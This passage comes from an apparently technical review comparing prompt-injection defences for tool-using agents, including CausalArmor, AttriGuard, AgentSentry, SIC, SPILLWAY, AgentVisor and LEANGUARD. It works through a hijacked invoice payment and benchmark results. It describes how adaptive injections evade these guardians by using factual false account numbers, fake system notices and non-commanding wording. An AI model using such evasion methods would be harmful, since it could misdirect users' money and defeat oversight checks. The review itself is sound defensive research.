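It then flags a tool output *S* if its influence exceeds that of the user's request *U*, less a margin τ:

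$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

The default is τ = 0, which flags any tool output with more influence than the request. A larger τ flags more. Dividing by length has no effect at the default, because it scales both sides equally. At other values of τ, it keeps the test from being stricter for short actions than for long ones.

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities this calculation needs, and running a large model once per document would be slow. CausalArmor therefore uses a small proxy model, Gemma-3-12B, to score the action the agent proposed. For *n* tool outputs, the proxy processes *n* + 2 versions of the input in one batch. This works only if the same text influences both models. Kim and colleagues tried proxies of several sizes with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Those above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all.

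If CausalArmor flags something, it does three things:

1. **Sanitize.** Another model rewrites only the flagged tool outputs, removing instructions and keeping facts relevant to the request.
2. **Mask the earlier reasoning.** CausalArmor replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged output with a placeholder.
3. **Regenerate.** The agent proposes a new action from the cleaned input, and CausalArmor executes it.

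Masking matters because the agent may already have accepted the attacker's claim. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a landlord's notice contained a planted claim that the agent had to make a transfer before it could see the whole file. Without masking, CausalArmor removed the claim from the notice, but the agent had already repeated it in its own reasoning and still made the transfer.

### The invoice in numbers

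Suppose the agent has read the supplier's invoice and an earlier email about delivery dates. The planted line in the invoice leads it to propose a payment to the attacker's account. The call is 20 tokens long, and the proxy gives these (invented) log-probabilities:

| Input to the proxy | log P(payment) | Influence of the missing part | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −4 | – | – |
| Without the user's request | −10 | 6 | 0.30 |
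| Without the invoice | −44 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Without the delivery email | −5 | 1 | 0.05 |

Removing the request makes the payment about 400 (e⁶) times less likely, and removing the invoice makes it practically impossible. Since 2.00 is more than 0.30, CausalArmor flags the invoice. The sanitizer should then delete the planted line and keep the supplier's own account number. CausalArmor doesn't flag the delivery email, although with τ = 0.3 it would sanitize that too.

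CausalArmor would probably flag a legitimate invoice too. Without the invoice, the proxy could only give each random digit of the supplier's account number a probability of about one in ten, which lowers the log-probability by about 2.3 per digit. A ten-digit number alone therefore gives the invoice an influence of about 23, and the request's influence may well be lower. The score doesn't distinguish a document that supplies a fact from one that gives an order. The mistake does fairly little harm, because CausalArmor sanitizes flagged text instead of blocking the action, and the payment can still go ahead if the sanitizer keeps the number.

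Removing one document at a time can also miss influence that several documents share. If two emails both support the attacker's payment, removing either one leaves the other, so both may get low influence scores. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen and suggest testing groups of documents together. In AgentDojo's multi-step attacks, however, they found that influence still concentrated in one passage at the decisive step.

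### CausalArmor's results

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with its standard attack text and two new attack texts, which Gemini 3 Pro wrote after seeing where the standard one failed. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the average over all three texts. The table also includes PromptArmor, which checks every tool output. Time is relative to the undefended agent when there is no attack.

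| Agent | Defence | Benign utility | Time | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 1.00 | 17.2% |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 2.44 | 0.3% |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4% | 1.00 | 8.2% |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.20 | 0.0% |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 6.5% |
| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 0.2% |
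| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 0.1% |

CausalArmor stops about as many attacks as PromptArmor, with much less delay and much less loss of utility. It still loses six or seven points of benign utility with the two stronger agents. Without masking, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%, and benign utility fell slightly.

DoomArena is a harder test, in which the agent serves customers of an online shop. A language model playing the attacker reads the conversation and rewrites the product catalogue to suit what has been said. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the ASR from 88.9% to 3.7% and benign utility from 73.6% to 71.0%, and tasks took 1.38 times as long. The detector PIGuard reduced the ASR to 5.6%, but benign utility dropped to 55.1%. The attacker, which Kim and colleagues call adaptive, adapts to the conversation. They don't describe it as knowing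 how CausalArmor works or learning from the guardian's decisions.

### What the bound guarantees

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds during a task of *T* steps:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \le T \cdot |\mathcal{Y}_{mal}| \cdot e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

Here |𝒴_mal| is the number of harmful actions available. Without the sanitized text, the right action's log-probability exceeds that of any harmful action by at least β, and the sanitized text adds at least γ to that gap. The right action is therefore at least e^(β+γ) times as likely as each harmful one, so no harmful action can have a probability above e^−(β+γ). Summing these limits over all harmful actions and all steps gives the bound.

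With ten steps and three harmful tools, the limit on the risk is 30 × e⁻⁶, or about 7%, if β + γ = 6. If β + γ = 3, the limit is about 1.5, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The limit is informative only when β + γ is above 3.4. Limiting the risk to 1% requires a value of 8, at which the right action is about 3,000 times as likely as each harmful one. Kim and colleagues don't estimate β + γ for any agent, so the formula doesn't give a risk for a real system.

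The bound also assumes the sanitizer works. A positive γ means the cleaned text favours the right action over every harmful one, at every step. Kim and colleagues show that sanitizing sharply reduces the influence of injected text in their AgentDojo runs, but an attacker needs only one case where sanitizing fails. The formula also counts harmful tools, but in the invoice example the harmful payment uses the same tool as the right one, and there are as many possible wrong payments as account numbers.

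CausalArmor doesn't catch the sanitizer's mistakes either. It executes the regenerated action without a second check, so if the planted line survives, the agent can propose the same payment again and CausalArmor will make it. Repeating the influence test would not be enough, because it would also keep flagging honest invoices. A better check might compare the new payment with the suspended one and, if they are identical, ask the user. Kim and colleagues advise against relying on CausalArmor alone and recommend user confirmation for high-risk actions. They also advise operators to keep the proxy model secret, since an attacker who knew which model it was could test attacks on a copy.

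### AttriGuard weakens the documents instead of removing them

Removing documents makes legitimate actions look suspicious, because the agent can no longer take actions that depend on them, such as paying an invoice. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the facts and weakens text that might act as a command. A language model rewrites each tool output at one of three levels. The mildest turns structured data, such as code-like records, into plain sentences. The middle level also puts instructions into the third person, so that "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The strictest also removes claims that one action is necessary for another.

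AttriGuard then runs the agent again with the user's request and the rewritten outputs. The second run receives a record of what the real agent has done so far, because two independent runs would soon diverge for harmless reasons. If the second run proposes the same call, AttriGuard executes it. If it proposes the same tool with different arguments, a language model decides whether the difference matters. Otherwise AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

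Rewriting keeps the invoice's facts, so a legitimate payment should pass. Suppose the invoice contains the supplier's number and a planted order to use another. After rewriting, the order no longer reads as a command, so the second run should pay the supplier and AttriGuard should detect that the recipients differ. The real agent keeps working from the original text, which matters for accuracy. In a test by He and colleagues, benign utility fell from 70.6% to 61.8% when the agent worked only from the rewritten text.

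AttriGuard stopped every static attack on AgentDojo, across four attack texts and four models. The tests excluded 62 of 944 cases, in which the attack needed no tools or the user had left the decision entirely to outside content, such as a to-do list. With the mildest rewriting, 12.2% of attacks still succeeded in one test. Tasks took about three times as long as without a defence.

The adaptive test used 61 AgentDojo cases and AttriGuard's strictest rewriting. A language model repeatedly revised the injection, using information about how AttriGuard works and which calls it had blocked. Within 200 attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 6.56% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.84% with Llama 3.3 70B. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini left the rate at 6.56%, whereas the rate against MELON rose from 82.0% to 90.2%. Some injections included instructions for AttriGuard's rewriting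 model to leave them unchanged, but this didn't work. Because 6.56% is only four of the 61 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. Still, the result at 500 attempts suggests that more attempts alone don't defeat AttriGuard.

### AgentSentry follows an attack over several turns

An injection can sit in the agent's context for several steps before it affects anything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, test for this each time a tool returns something. AgentSentry saves the agent's state and can run it from there in four ways, again without executing anything:

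| | Original tool output | Cleaned tool output |
|---|---|---|
| **User's request** | What is the agent about to do? | Does it still do that? |
| **Probe** | What would the output make it do? | Has that action gone? |

The probe is a fixed question that replaces the user's request. It asks whether the outside text contains an attempt to control the agent and, if so, for the exact passages and the action they would lead to. Program code deletes those passages to make the cleaned version. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both the action the agent is about to take and the one the probe revealed disappear when the agent is re-run on the cleaned version.

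In one AgentDojo case, a user wants to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains an order to forward the user's unread email. The probe reveals the order as soon as the agent reads the calendar. The agent next proposes to look up a contact and create the event. AgentSentry allows both actions because the agent still proposes them when re-run on the cleaned text. The agent then proposes to read the unread email, but it doesn't propose this when re-run on the cleaned text, so AgentSentry flags the action. The agent continues from the cleaned text and finishes scheduling the lunch.

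Two further rules deal with slower attacks. AgentSentry raises an alarm if a consequential action matches one that a probe revealed within the last three tool returns, or if the scores over three returns shift from the user's request towards the outside text. The second rule, the trend rule, is crude. Each score is 0 or 1 and missing scores count as 0, so a single positive result after two missing ones looks like a trend. But it catches attacks that the other rules miss. In 48 long tasks, the agent was supposed to email the right person, but the attacker tried to make it gather too much information first. Seven of these attacks succeeded with the trend rule and 43 without it. In another 48 long tasks, the attacker changed the recipient. Across all 96 tasks, 11.5% of attacks succeeded with the trend rule.

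Unlike CausalArmor, AgentSentry also checks new actions after an alarm, allowing one only if each sensitive argument is supported by the user's request, the trusted state or the text that remains after cleaning. On AgentDojo, none of the 949 attacks succeeded with any of three models, which puts the true success rate of such attacks below about 0.4% for each model. Harmless tasks took 2.2 times as long.

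Zhang and colleagues tested the other three systems on the same cases. The ranges span the results for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3-Max, with each model's results averaged over three static attack texts. False positives are harmless tasks in which the guardian intervened.

| Defence | ASR | Utility under attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26–39% | 40–58% | 0% |
| MELON | 1–2% | 28–41% | 14–24% |
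| CausalArmor | 12–13% | 48–56% | 45–66% |
| AttriGuard | 2–7% | 68–75% | 21–26% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 72–82% | 2–5% |

CausalArmor and AttriGuard do worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in their own developers' tests. The models and attack texts differ, and Zhang and colleagues kept the cases that He and colleagues had removed. Developers also tend to tune their own system more carefully than its rivals. CausalArmor's many interventions on harmless tasks fit the honest invoice example, although its small delays in Kim and colleagues' tests suggest that it intervened less often there.

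### Injections close to the user's own task

All the successful adaptive attacks on AttriGuard made the agent open a particular website. Because looking up more information is a plausible part of many tasks, the attacker could drop the commanding language and merely mention that the site had more details. Rewriting then had no commands left to weaken, and the agent opened the site in the second run too.

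AgentSentry failed in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues wrote 36 attacks aimed at specific parts of its design, 19 of which worked on the undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17 of those 19. The other two stated a false recipient as an ordinary fact, with no instruction attached. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who revised them after each failure might get more past AgentSentry.

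An attacker could do the same to the invoice by replacing only the supplier's account number. AttriGuard's rewritten invoice would still contain the false number, so the agent would pay that account in both runs. AgentSentry's probe would find no passage to quote, so cleaning would leave the text unchanged. CausalArmor would flag the invoice, but its sanitizer would find no instruction to remove, and the agent would propose the same payment again. MELON would probably stop the payment, just as it stops payments for honest invoices that ask for a transfer.

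The tests measure which text an action depends on, and a payment depends on the invoice whether the account number is true or false. He et al. acknowledge that attribution can't verify the authenticity of content to which the user has delegated a decision. A second source can help distinguish the two cases. If the agent's input also includes last month's payment to the supplier, the agent can find the account number without an honest invoice, so the invoice's influence falls. A payment to a false number would still depend on the invoice alone. CausalArmor would then flag only the false invoice, but it would still have to hold the payment for the user instead of sanitizing the text and trying again.

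## Repairing the input or the action

A guardian that holds a suspicious payment protects the user's money but leaves the bill unpaid. If it blocks every step that looks suspicious, an attacker can stop an agent's work just by planting text that triggers a block. Many designers therefore try to repair the step by removing the attacker's influence, so that the user's task can continue.

Ying and colleagues measured the difference with AgentVisor, which audits an agent's tool calls. Under indirect attack, agents completed 13.3% of users' tasks when AgentVisor only blocked the calls that failed its audit, and 66.7% when it explained the problem and let the agent try again. The attacks alone can't easily explain this gap. Even the strongest attack text in the study hijacked fewer than half of the undefended runs, so blocking only the hijacked calls should have left far more than 13% of the tasks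 intact. Unless this comparison used unusually hard cases, the audit was probably blocking harmless calls too, and agents recovered when they tried again.

A repair can change what the agent reads or what it does. Cleaning the input keeps the attacker's text away from the agent, but the sanitizer usually has to work before anyone knows what the agent will do with the text. CausalArmor is an exception, because Kim and colleagues run the sanitizer only after the agent proposes a suspicious action, and they show it the user's request and the definition of the proposed tool. A guardian that corrects the action can see what the agent is trying to do, but by then the agent has already read the attacker's text.

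### SIC rewrites every tool output

Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, present SIC (Soft Instruction Control), which cleans each tool output before the agent reads it. SIC doesn't try to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. It treats the user's request as the only legitimate instruction and neutralises all the others. Applied to the supplier's invoice, the procedure runs as follows:

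1. **Plant a test sentence.** SIC adds a known, harmless instruction to the end of the invoice. The published one is an order to clean the windows.
2. **Rewrite.** A language model replaces every instruction in the text with a placeholder. In other settings it deletes the instructions or rephrases them as information.
3. **Repeat.** SIC can run these two steps several times, each time on the result of the previous pass.
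4. **Look for the test sentence.** If it is still there, the rewriting has failed, perhaps because something in the invoice interfered with the model. SIC then halts the agent.
5. **Inspect again.** A model reads the rewritten invoice, first whole and then in chunks, and decides whether any instruction remains. If one does, SIC halts the agent.
6. **Release.** SIC deletes the placeholders and passes the text on.

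The test sentence is a clever way to check the rewriting model. If a planted line gets the model to leave text unchanged, the model will probably leave the test sentence unchanged too, which reveals the attack.

In the published algorithm, SIC runs a fixed number of passes and inspects the text only at the end, although the paper's abstract describes a loop that continues until the text is clean or a limit is reached. Walter and colleagues chose the fixed number so that nothing in the text can influence the order of the steps. As a result, if SIC finds an instruction at the end, it halts instead of attempting another repair. In their main experiments, SIC ran one pass without splitting the text into chunks, because that was enough to stop the fixed attacks. This setup needs two model calls for each tool output. Extra passes generally lowered benign utility, and splitting the text into chunks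 caused more false alarms.

The table shows results for GPT-4o under AgentDojo's "important message" attack.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | 55.7% | 50.7% | 0.0% |
| MELON | 70.1% | 23.5% | 0.4% |
| PIGuard | 46.4% | 16.2% | 3.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 79.4% | 33.7% | 26.0% |
| ProtectAI | 41.2% | 21.5% | 6.3% |

With SIC, the agent continues with the cleaned text, so an attack disrupts the user's task very little. MELON ends the run when it detects an attack, and its utility drops by about two thirds.

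SIC reduces an agent's utility most when there is no attack. Walter and colleagues call the loss minor, but their comparison doesn't include an undefended agent. When Zhu and colleagues tested MELON, they measured a benign utility of 80.4% for undefended GPT-4o, which is close to the figure for Prompt Guard here. If that is the right baseline, SIC lowers benign utility by about 25 percentage points. Benign documents contain many phrases that resemble instructions, such as "please note that", and SIC removes them. Rephrasing causes a similar problem, because some models no longer pay when "please pay the amount" becomes a statement that payment can be made.

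Walter and colleagues also tried to break SIC with a genetic algorithm, in which a strong language model repeatedly generates variants of an injection. The attacker had complete knowledge of the defence and ran a separate search for each case. On a subset of AgentDojo, 15% of these attacks succeeded against SIC, compared with 75% against an undefended agent and 49% against PIGuard, the next best defence in the test.

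The successful attacks mostly avoided giving commands. Some described a task in a machine-readable format, and the agent carried it out. Others imitated official system notices or reported a fault that made the attacker's next step look necessary. SIC searches for commands, so it finds little in such texts. Walter and colleagues suggest banning structured tool calls from outside content, which might stop the first kind of attack but not the other two.

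The final inspection would be weak protection by itself. In another stress test, attack texts got past the detector 99% of the time when it read the whole text at once. The complete procedure let through only 4 of 144 banking attacks, partly because many texts that fooled the detector no longer worked as instructions after rewriting.

### Tasks that depend on an instruction

SIC's assumption that only the user gives legitimate instructions often fails for agents that work with software. A README file, for instance, may explain which command to run first. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *No More, No Less*. They started from 89 command-line tasks, moved a necessary detail from each user request into a file or command output that the agent would come across, and placed an irrelevant instruction next to it. In one task, the user wants some missing database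 records back. The necessary detail is a note explaining that a log file is corrupted and needs fixing, and the irrelevant instruction is to save the operating system's kernel version.

SIC removed both kinds of note. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent carried out the irrelevant instruction in 3% of runs, down from 65%, but it also completed only 1% of tasks, down from 36%. The other two models showed the same pattern. This is a deliberately hard test of usefulness because every task depended on a hidden detail, and it provides little evidence about security because the irrelevant instructions were harmless. But it shows how badly a sanitizer can fail when the task needs the text it removes.

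Task Shield, which compares instructions and actions with the user's goals, did much better with GPT-5.4 mini. The agent carried out the irrelevant instruction in 7% of runs and still completed 33% of the tasks. The improvement didn't carry over to the other two models, probably because Task Shield uses the protected model to judge relevance. Some models can already distinguish necessary details from irrelevant instructions without a guardian. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions it came across, and after seeing the necessary detail it completed 77% of the tasks it could solve when given full instructions. GPT-5.5 used the details more often (85%) but ignored only 27% of the irrelevant instructions.

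### Removing tokens or sentences

Other sanitizers try to remove less text. *CommandSans* (2025) describes a small classifier that marks the tokens in a tool output that belong to an instruction aimed at an AI system. The guardian deletes the marked tokens and the agent continues with the rest. The guardian does not have to decide whether an instruction is malicious, and a sentence asking a human customer to pay should remain because it is not aimed at an AI system.

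The classifier also avoids a weakness of SIC's rewriting model, which can follow the instructions it is supposed to remove. The classifier is based on BERT, an older kind of language model that labels text instead of generating it, so it can't follow instructions. Its developers trained it on ordinary instruction data, without examples of injections. The reported attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 34% to 3%, with no loss of utility. A false statement addressed to people, such as a notice that the supplier has a new bank account, would fall outside what the classifier looks for.

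*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the text to a separate model and tells it to follow any instructions it finds there. The model generates a single token, and PISanitizer removes the parts of the text that received the most attention when the model generated it. The model has no tools, so following a planted instruction does no harm at this stage. This method creates a dilemma for attackers, because an instruction that draws more of the model's attention is also easier to detect.

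Geng and colleagues designed PISanitizer for long documents, where an injection is a tiny part of the text that detectors often miss. PISanitizer takes about 1.8 seconds to clean a few thousand tokens, and they found attack success rates close to zero, including under adaptive attacks. They assume the document contains only data. A to-do list breaks this assumption because a useful item should attract the model's attention just as an attacker's item does.

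*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) presents SONAR, a system that works with whole sentences. SONAR links the sentences of the user's request and the outside text in a graph, and scores the links using natural language inference, which estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It flags the sentences that depart from the user's task, then removes them together with related neighbours in the graph. Datta and colleagues report attack success rates of nearly zero, well below the rates with nine other defences.

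Removing neighbours helps when an attacker spreads an instruction over several sentences, but it can also remove useful content. For example, the sentence that states the amount due may be closely related to the one that names a false account. The contradiction scores could help if the invoice contains both the supplier's account number and the false one, but they don't show which is which.

### SPILLWAY and the benchmark's own attack

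*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) cleans the input with fixed rules instead of a model, and also checks where each action goes. The check accepts a recipient or account if the user named it, or if a trusted tool returned it in a field meant for such values, like the sender field of an email. An address in the body of an email doesn't count. Further rules admit destinations the user described indirectly.

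SPILLWAY can send a refused call to a judge, a local language model that may restore the call if the user's request implies both the recipient and the content. The sanitizer's record of the instructions it removed also serves as evidence at this stage, because SPILLWAY never asks the judge about an account or address in that record.

When Lim and colleagues ran the judge without the sanitizer, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice. In the run with the sanitizer, the sanitizer removed the text containing the attacker's account, so the judge never evaluated it.

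The sanitizer removes forged chat turns and three kinds of text:

- text inside the markers of AgentDojo's standard attack template, or in that template's "important message" form
- text that addresses the agent about its task or its answer, imitates a new turn in the conversation, or dictates a tool call
- a claim that a payee's account has changed, together with the new account

The rule for AgentDojo's template is a problem for the evaluation because Lim and colleagues used the same template in their main test. They ran SPILLWAY with three models in AgentDojo's four environments, and none of the 2,847 attacks reached the attacker's target. Taken alone, that result could simply mean that the rule matches the benchmark's template.

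The component tests partly answer this objection. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the destination check stopped every attack without help from the sanitizer, so the attack success rate of zero doesn't depend on matching the template, at least while the judge is switched off. But once the judge can restore payments, security in the bill-paying case relies on the sanitizer recognising the attacker's text.

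The utility figures depend on the template more directly. Adding the sanitizer to the destination check raised utility under attack by 10.5 percentage points in the Slack environment and 10.0 in the travel one, because an agent that never reads the attacker's order keeps working on the user's task. The sanitizer would miss more attacks with unfamiliar wording, and the gain would shrink. SPILLWAY's utility under attack averaged 47.4% across all the models and environments, compared with 45.3% for DRIFT, so a change in wording could easily erase its lead.

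Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks that other teams had generated for other targets. SPILLWAY stopped all 389 from AutoDojo, but four of those had served as examples when Lim's team wrote the rules for addresses and changed accounts. The team also tested two held-out sets of 144 banking attacks. Two attacks succeeded in one set and none in the other, but half of the texts in the second set were the standard template again. Attacks from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 0.6% of the time. These are good results for simple rules, and the sanitizer and destination check add almost no delay. But all the attacks were replays, so nobody in the study revised an attack after seeing SPILLWAY block it.

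The rule about changed accounts would also remove a genuine notice from a supplier that had switched banks. If an attacker replaced the account number without announcing a change, the rule would not match, and the judge might have to decide.

### AgentVisor explains the problem and allows one more try

AgentVisor leaves the input alone and corrects the proposed action. Its supervisor, a language model, sees a structured history instead of the raw outside content. For each earlier step, the history contains only the tool's name, its arguments and a short summary or status of the result. The call has to pass three audits in order:

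1. **Suitability.** Does the operator's instruction allow an assistant in this role to use this tool? This is mainly a defence against direct injection.
2. **Taint.** Does the purpose of the call follow from the user's request or from a legitimate earlier step? If the user asked for a summary of an email, a call that forwards the email fails.
3. **Integrity.** Do the arguments fit the people, limits and targets that the user named or that earlier steps established? A message to the wrong recipient fails.

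When a call fails, AgentVisor returns what Ying and colleagues call a semantic exception. It has five fields, which give the audit that failed, the rule the call broke, the reason, the constraints on the next attempt and the goal the agent should pursue. For the forwarded email, the constraints might forbid sharing data or contacting outsiders, and the goal would be to write the summary. Let *E_t* be this exception and *H̃* the structured history. The agent's second attempt is

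$$T'_t = A(I_{sys}, I_u, \tilde{H}_{t-1}, E_t)$$

The outside content *C_t*, which was an input to the agent's first decision, is missing here. Taken literally, this means the agent revises its call without seeing the attacker's text. That makes the second attempt safer, although a summary of a tool's result could still carry the attacker's claim. Omitting *C_t* could also leave the agent without facts it needs. For example, after a rejected invoice payment, the agent would know the amount due only if the summary had included it.

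Ying and colleagues report a headline attack success rate of 0.65% and a utility loss of 1.45%. The table breaks down the attack success rate, using their AgentDojo results with GPT-4o.

| Attack texts | ASR, no defence | ASR, AgentVisor | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, AgentVisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weaker texts, average | 2.7% | 0.3% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| "Important message" text | 45.1% | 0.7% | 57.7% | 63.8% |
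| All seven, average | 8.8% | 0.4% | 70.4% | 72.7% |

The average over all seven texts is 0.37%, which is better than the headline figure of 0.65%. The headline figure is exactly the average over the four texts that succeeded at least once, so Ying and colleagues may have left out the three that never did. The utility loss is the average of a drop of 2.9 percentage points on a benchmark of direct injections and no drop on AgentDojo.

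The six weaker texts test AgentVisor poorly because their attack success rates were all below 4% without a defence. For the plainest of them, AgentVisor reduced the rate by about one percentage point, while utility under attack fell by eleven points. The evidence that AgentVisor stops indirect injection comes mostly from the seventh text. Direct injections succeeded between 83% and 97% of the time against the undefended GPT-4o agent, and AgentVisor stopped all of them.

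Removing the audits one at a time confirms that they have different functions. Without the suitability audit, 39.0% of direct attacks succeeded. Indirect attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time without the taint audit and 8.9% of the time without the integrity audit.

AgentVisor runs the corrected call without auditing it again. When Ying and colleagues allowed two or three corrections, the attack success rate stayed at 1.73% in both cases. Utility under attack rose only from 73.2% to 74.9%, while the time taken nearly doubled. AgentVisor has to audit a corrected call to decide whether it needs another correction, so these results suggest that a second audit would have caught no additional attacks. The attacks that succeeded had presumably passed the first audit.

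That is reassuring about fixed attack texts, but the study's adaptive test didn't target the unaudited call. It only added text telling the defence to skip its checks, which had no effect on a supervisor that never reads outside content.

The invoice with a false account number would probably pass all three audits, just as it could pass VIGIL's checks. A stricter integrity audit could reject any account the user hadn't named, but the exception it raised couldn't supply the correct one.

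### LEANGUARD searches for a permitted call

AgentVisor relies on the agent to find a better action. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show in *LEANGUARD* how a program can sometimes find one and prove that the rules allow it. They write an operator's policy in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. A call may run only if a rule permits it, no rule forbids it, it meets every requirement that applies, and no check fails with an error. The facts for these checks come from the operator's database and a log of past events, so a planted sentence saying that the customer has already agreed has no effect on them.

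When LEANGUARD denies a call because of its arguments, a search looks for a small change that would make it acceptable. Let *x* be the proposed arguments and 𝒞 a finite list of alternatives. The search needs an *x′* for which

$$\exists x' \in \mathcal{C}: \ \text{EditOK}(x, x') \wedge D_P(x') = \text{allow}$$

*EditOK* defines which changes preserve the user's intention, and *D_P* is the policy's decision. Suppose an account has a budget of 100 and has already spent 60. A request to spend 70 would exceed the budget, but the search can change it to 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. Lean then checks a proof that the policy admits the new call, and neither step uses a language model.

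Sankar and colleagues tested the search on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Agents built on five Qwen models had received 1,613 policy denials, 252 of them caused by argument values. The search found a proved repair for 88 of the 252 (35%), typically in 2 milliseconds. 64 of these repairs directed a refund to the original payment method. Most of the other denials needed something an edit can't provide, such as the customer's approval or an earlier step.

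The search ran only on recorded calls, after the conversations had ended, so no agent received these repairs. In 22 cases the agent later made the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs are sensible, but agents that found the correction may have been doing better in general.

A proof of admissibility also shows only that the policy allows the new call, not that the user wants it. If the policy allows payments only to saved payees, replacing the invoice's false account with the supplier's saved one would be an excellent repair. Replacing it with another saved payee's account would be equally admissible, and only a well-written *EditOK* would rule it out.

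During the tests, the agents did receive feedback that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Compared with a bare refusal, this feedback raised the number of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48, and reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be chance, while unguarded agents completed 72.7% of tasks. Even with an explanation, agents recovered only 9% of the actions that LEANGUARD had denied. That is far from AgentVisor's large gains, though the rules didn't allow many of the denied actions in any form.

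Sankar and colleagues measured injections separately, on a benchmark called DTap. LEANGUARD with feedback cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read data, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telephone company is a fairer test because its ordinary tasks rarely require changing data. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and task completion stayed at about 75%.

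### Pass, block or feedback

Correction by feedback can also help with ordinary mistakes. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios involving tasks such as email, calendars and customer service. In 182 of these, the tools returned an error, incomplete data, far too much data, several possible matches or a planted instruction. The paper sorts the agents' failures into five types. The ranges cover the six models on three software frameworks.

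| Type of failure | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required call | Creating an event without checking for conflicts | 35.5–57.2% |
| Repeating a call | Calling the same unsuitable tool again | 20.2–32.2% |
| Wrong tool | Looking for free time when the task needs a conflict check | 12.5–25.3% |
| Invalid or missing arguments | Giving a date in the wrong format | 4.5–16.6% |
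| Wrong order | Cancelling an order before checking that it is eligible | 0.6–4.4% |

Naik and colleagues then added three guardrails that check each proposed call before it runs. One checks the arguments, another looks for required calls the agent has skipped, and the third looks for irrelevant or redundant calls. The guardrails let a call pass, block it, or return feedback so the agent can revise its plan. The revised call goes through the same checks. After two unsuccessful retries, the system blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

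With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and caused 2 of the 429 that had succeeded without them to fail. Each of the six models improved by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, more than it did with safety instructions in the prompt.

These figures cover every kind of failure, and Naik and colleagues don't give an attack success rate for the planted instructions. None of the five failure types describes a hijacked agent very well, because a payment to an attacker can use the right tool, in the right order, with correctly formatted arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the guardrails and graded the results, so the guardrails may have corrected agents towards the grader's preferences. Its grades agreed with human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases, but that check didn't address this bias.

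### Keeping the content and checking the result

A repair has to remove the attacker's influence and keep the information the task needs. Attack success rates measure only whether the influence is gone. Utility scores can also miss lost information, because an answer may look complete after a defence has deleted part of the source. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) describes a benchmark that distinguishes removing the influence from losing the information. Each document contains an instruction that is also part of the data. For instance, if the task is to translate a set of product reviews and one review contains an instruction to ignore the others, a correct translation includes that instruction. A model can obey it, translate it or omit it, and most tests would count omission as a success.

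None of the 48 configurations in the study scored high on both security and content preservation. DefensiveTokens, a defence for Llama 3.1 8B, resisted 98.1% of the embedded instructions but preserved only 46.3% of the content. SecAlign, a training method, resisted 99.3% and preserved 73.9%. The study covers models and their built-in defences, not separate sanitizers, but a sanitizer that deletes every instruction would also fail to preserve content. Further training on the benchmark reduced the trade-off in editing tasks, raising preservation from 46.5% to 83.2% while security stayed above 99%.

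An agent that makes payments can still work with more of its input text removed than a translator can, as long as the amount due remains. An operator can check whether the sanitizer removes needed details by running it on ordinary invoices and comparing the amounts, dates and account numbers before and after.

The repaired version also needs its own check. AgentVisor and CausalArmor both skip it and proceed as if the repair worked, just when the guardian has the best reason to suspect an attack. In LEANGUARD, a repaired call would have to pass the full policy again, because the proof holds only for the database state in which the search found it.

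Rechecking works only if the number of attempts is limited. Suppose a check misses 2% of harmful calls, independently each time, and a hijacked agent keeps proposing the attacker's payment. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 2% after one attempt, 5.9% after three and 64% after fifty. Naik and colleagues' limit of two retries before handing the decision to a person is sensible.

Their guardrails are weaker than AgentVisor in one respect, because they read the agent's whole conversation, including any text the attacker has planted there. The two designs would combine well, since a supervisor that receives only the request and the structured history could audit the revised payment as strictly as the original and pass it to the user if it fails again.

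## Guardian checks in released products

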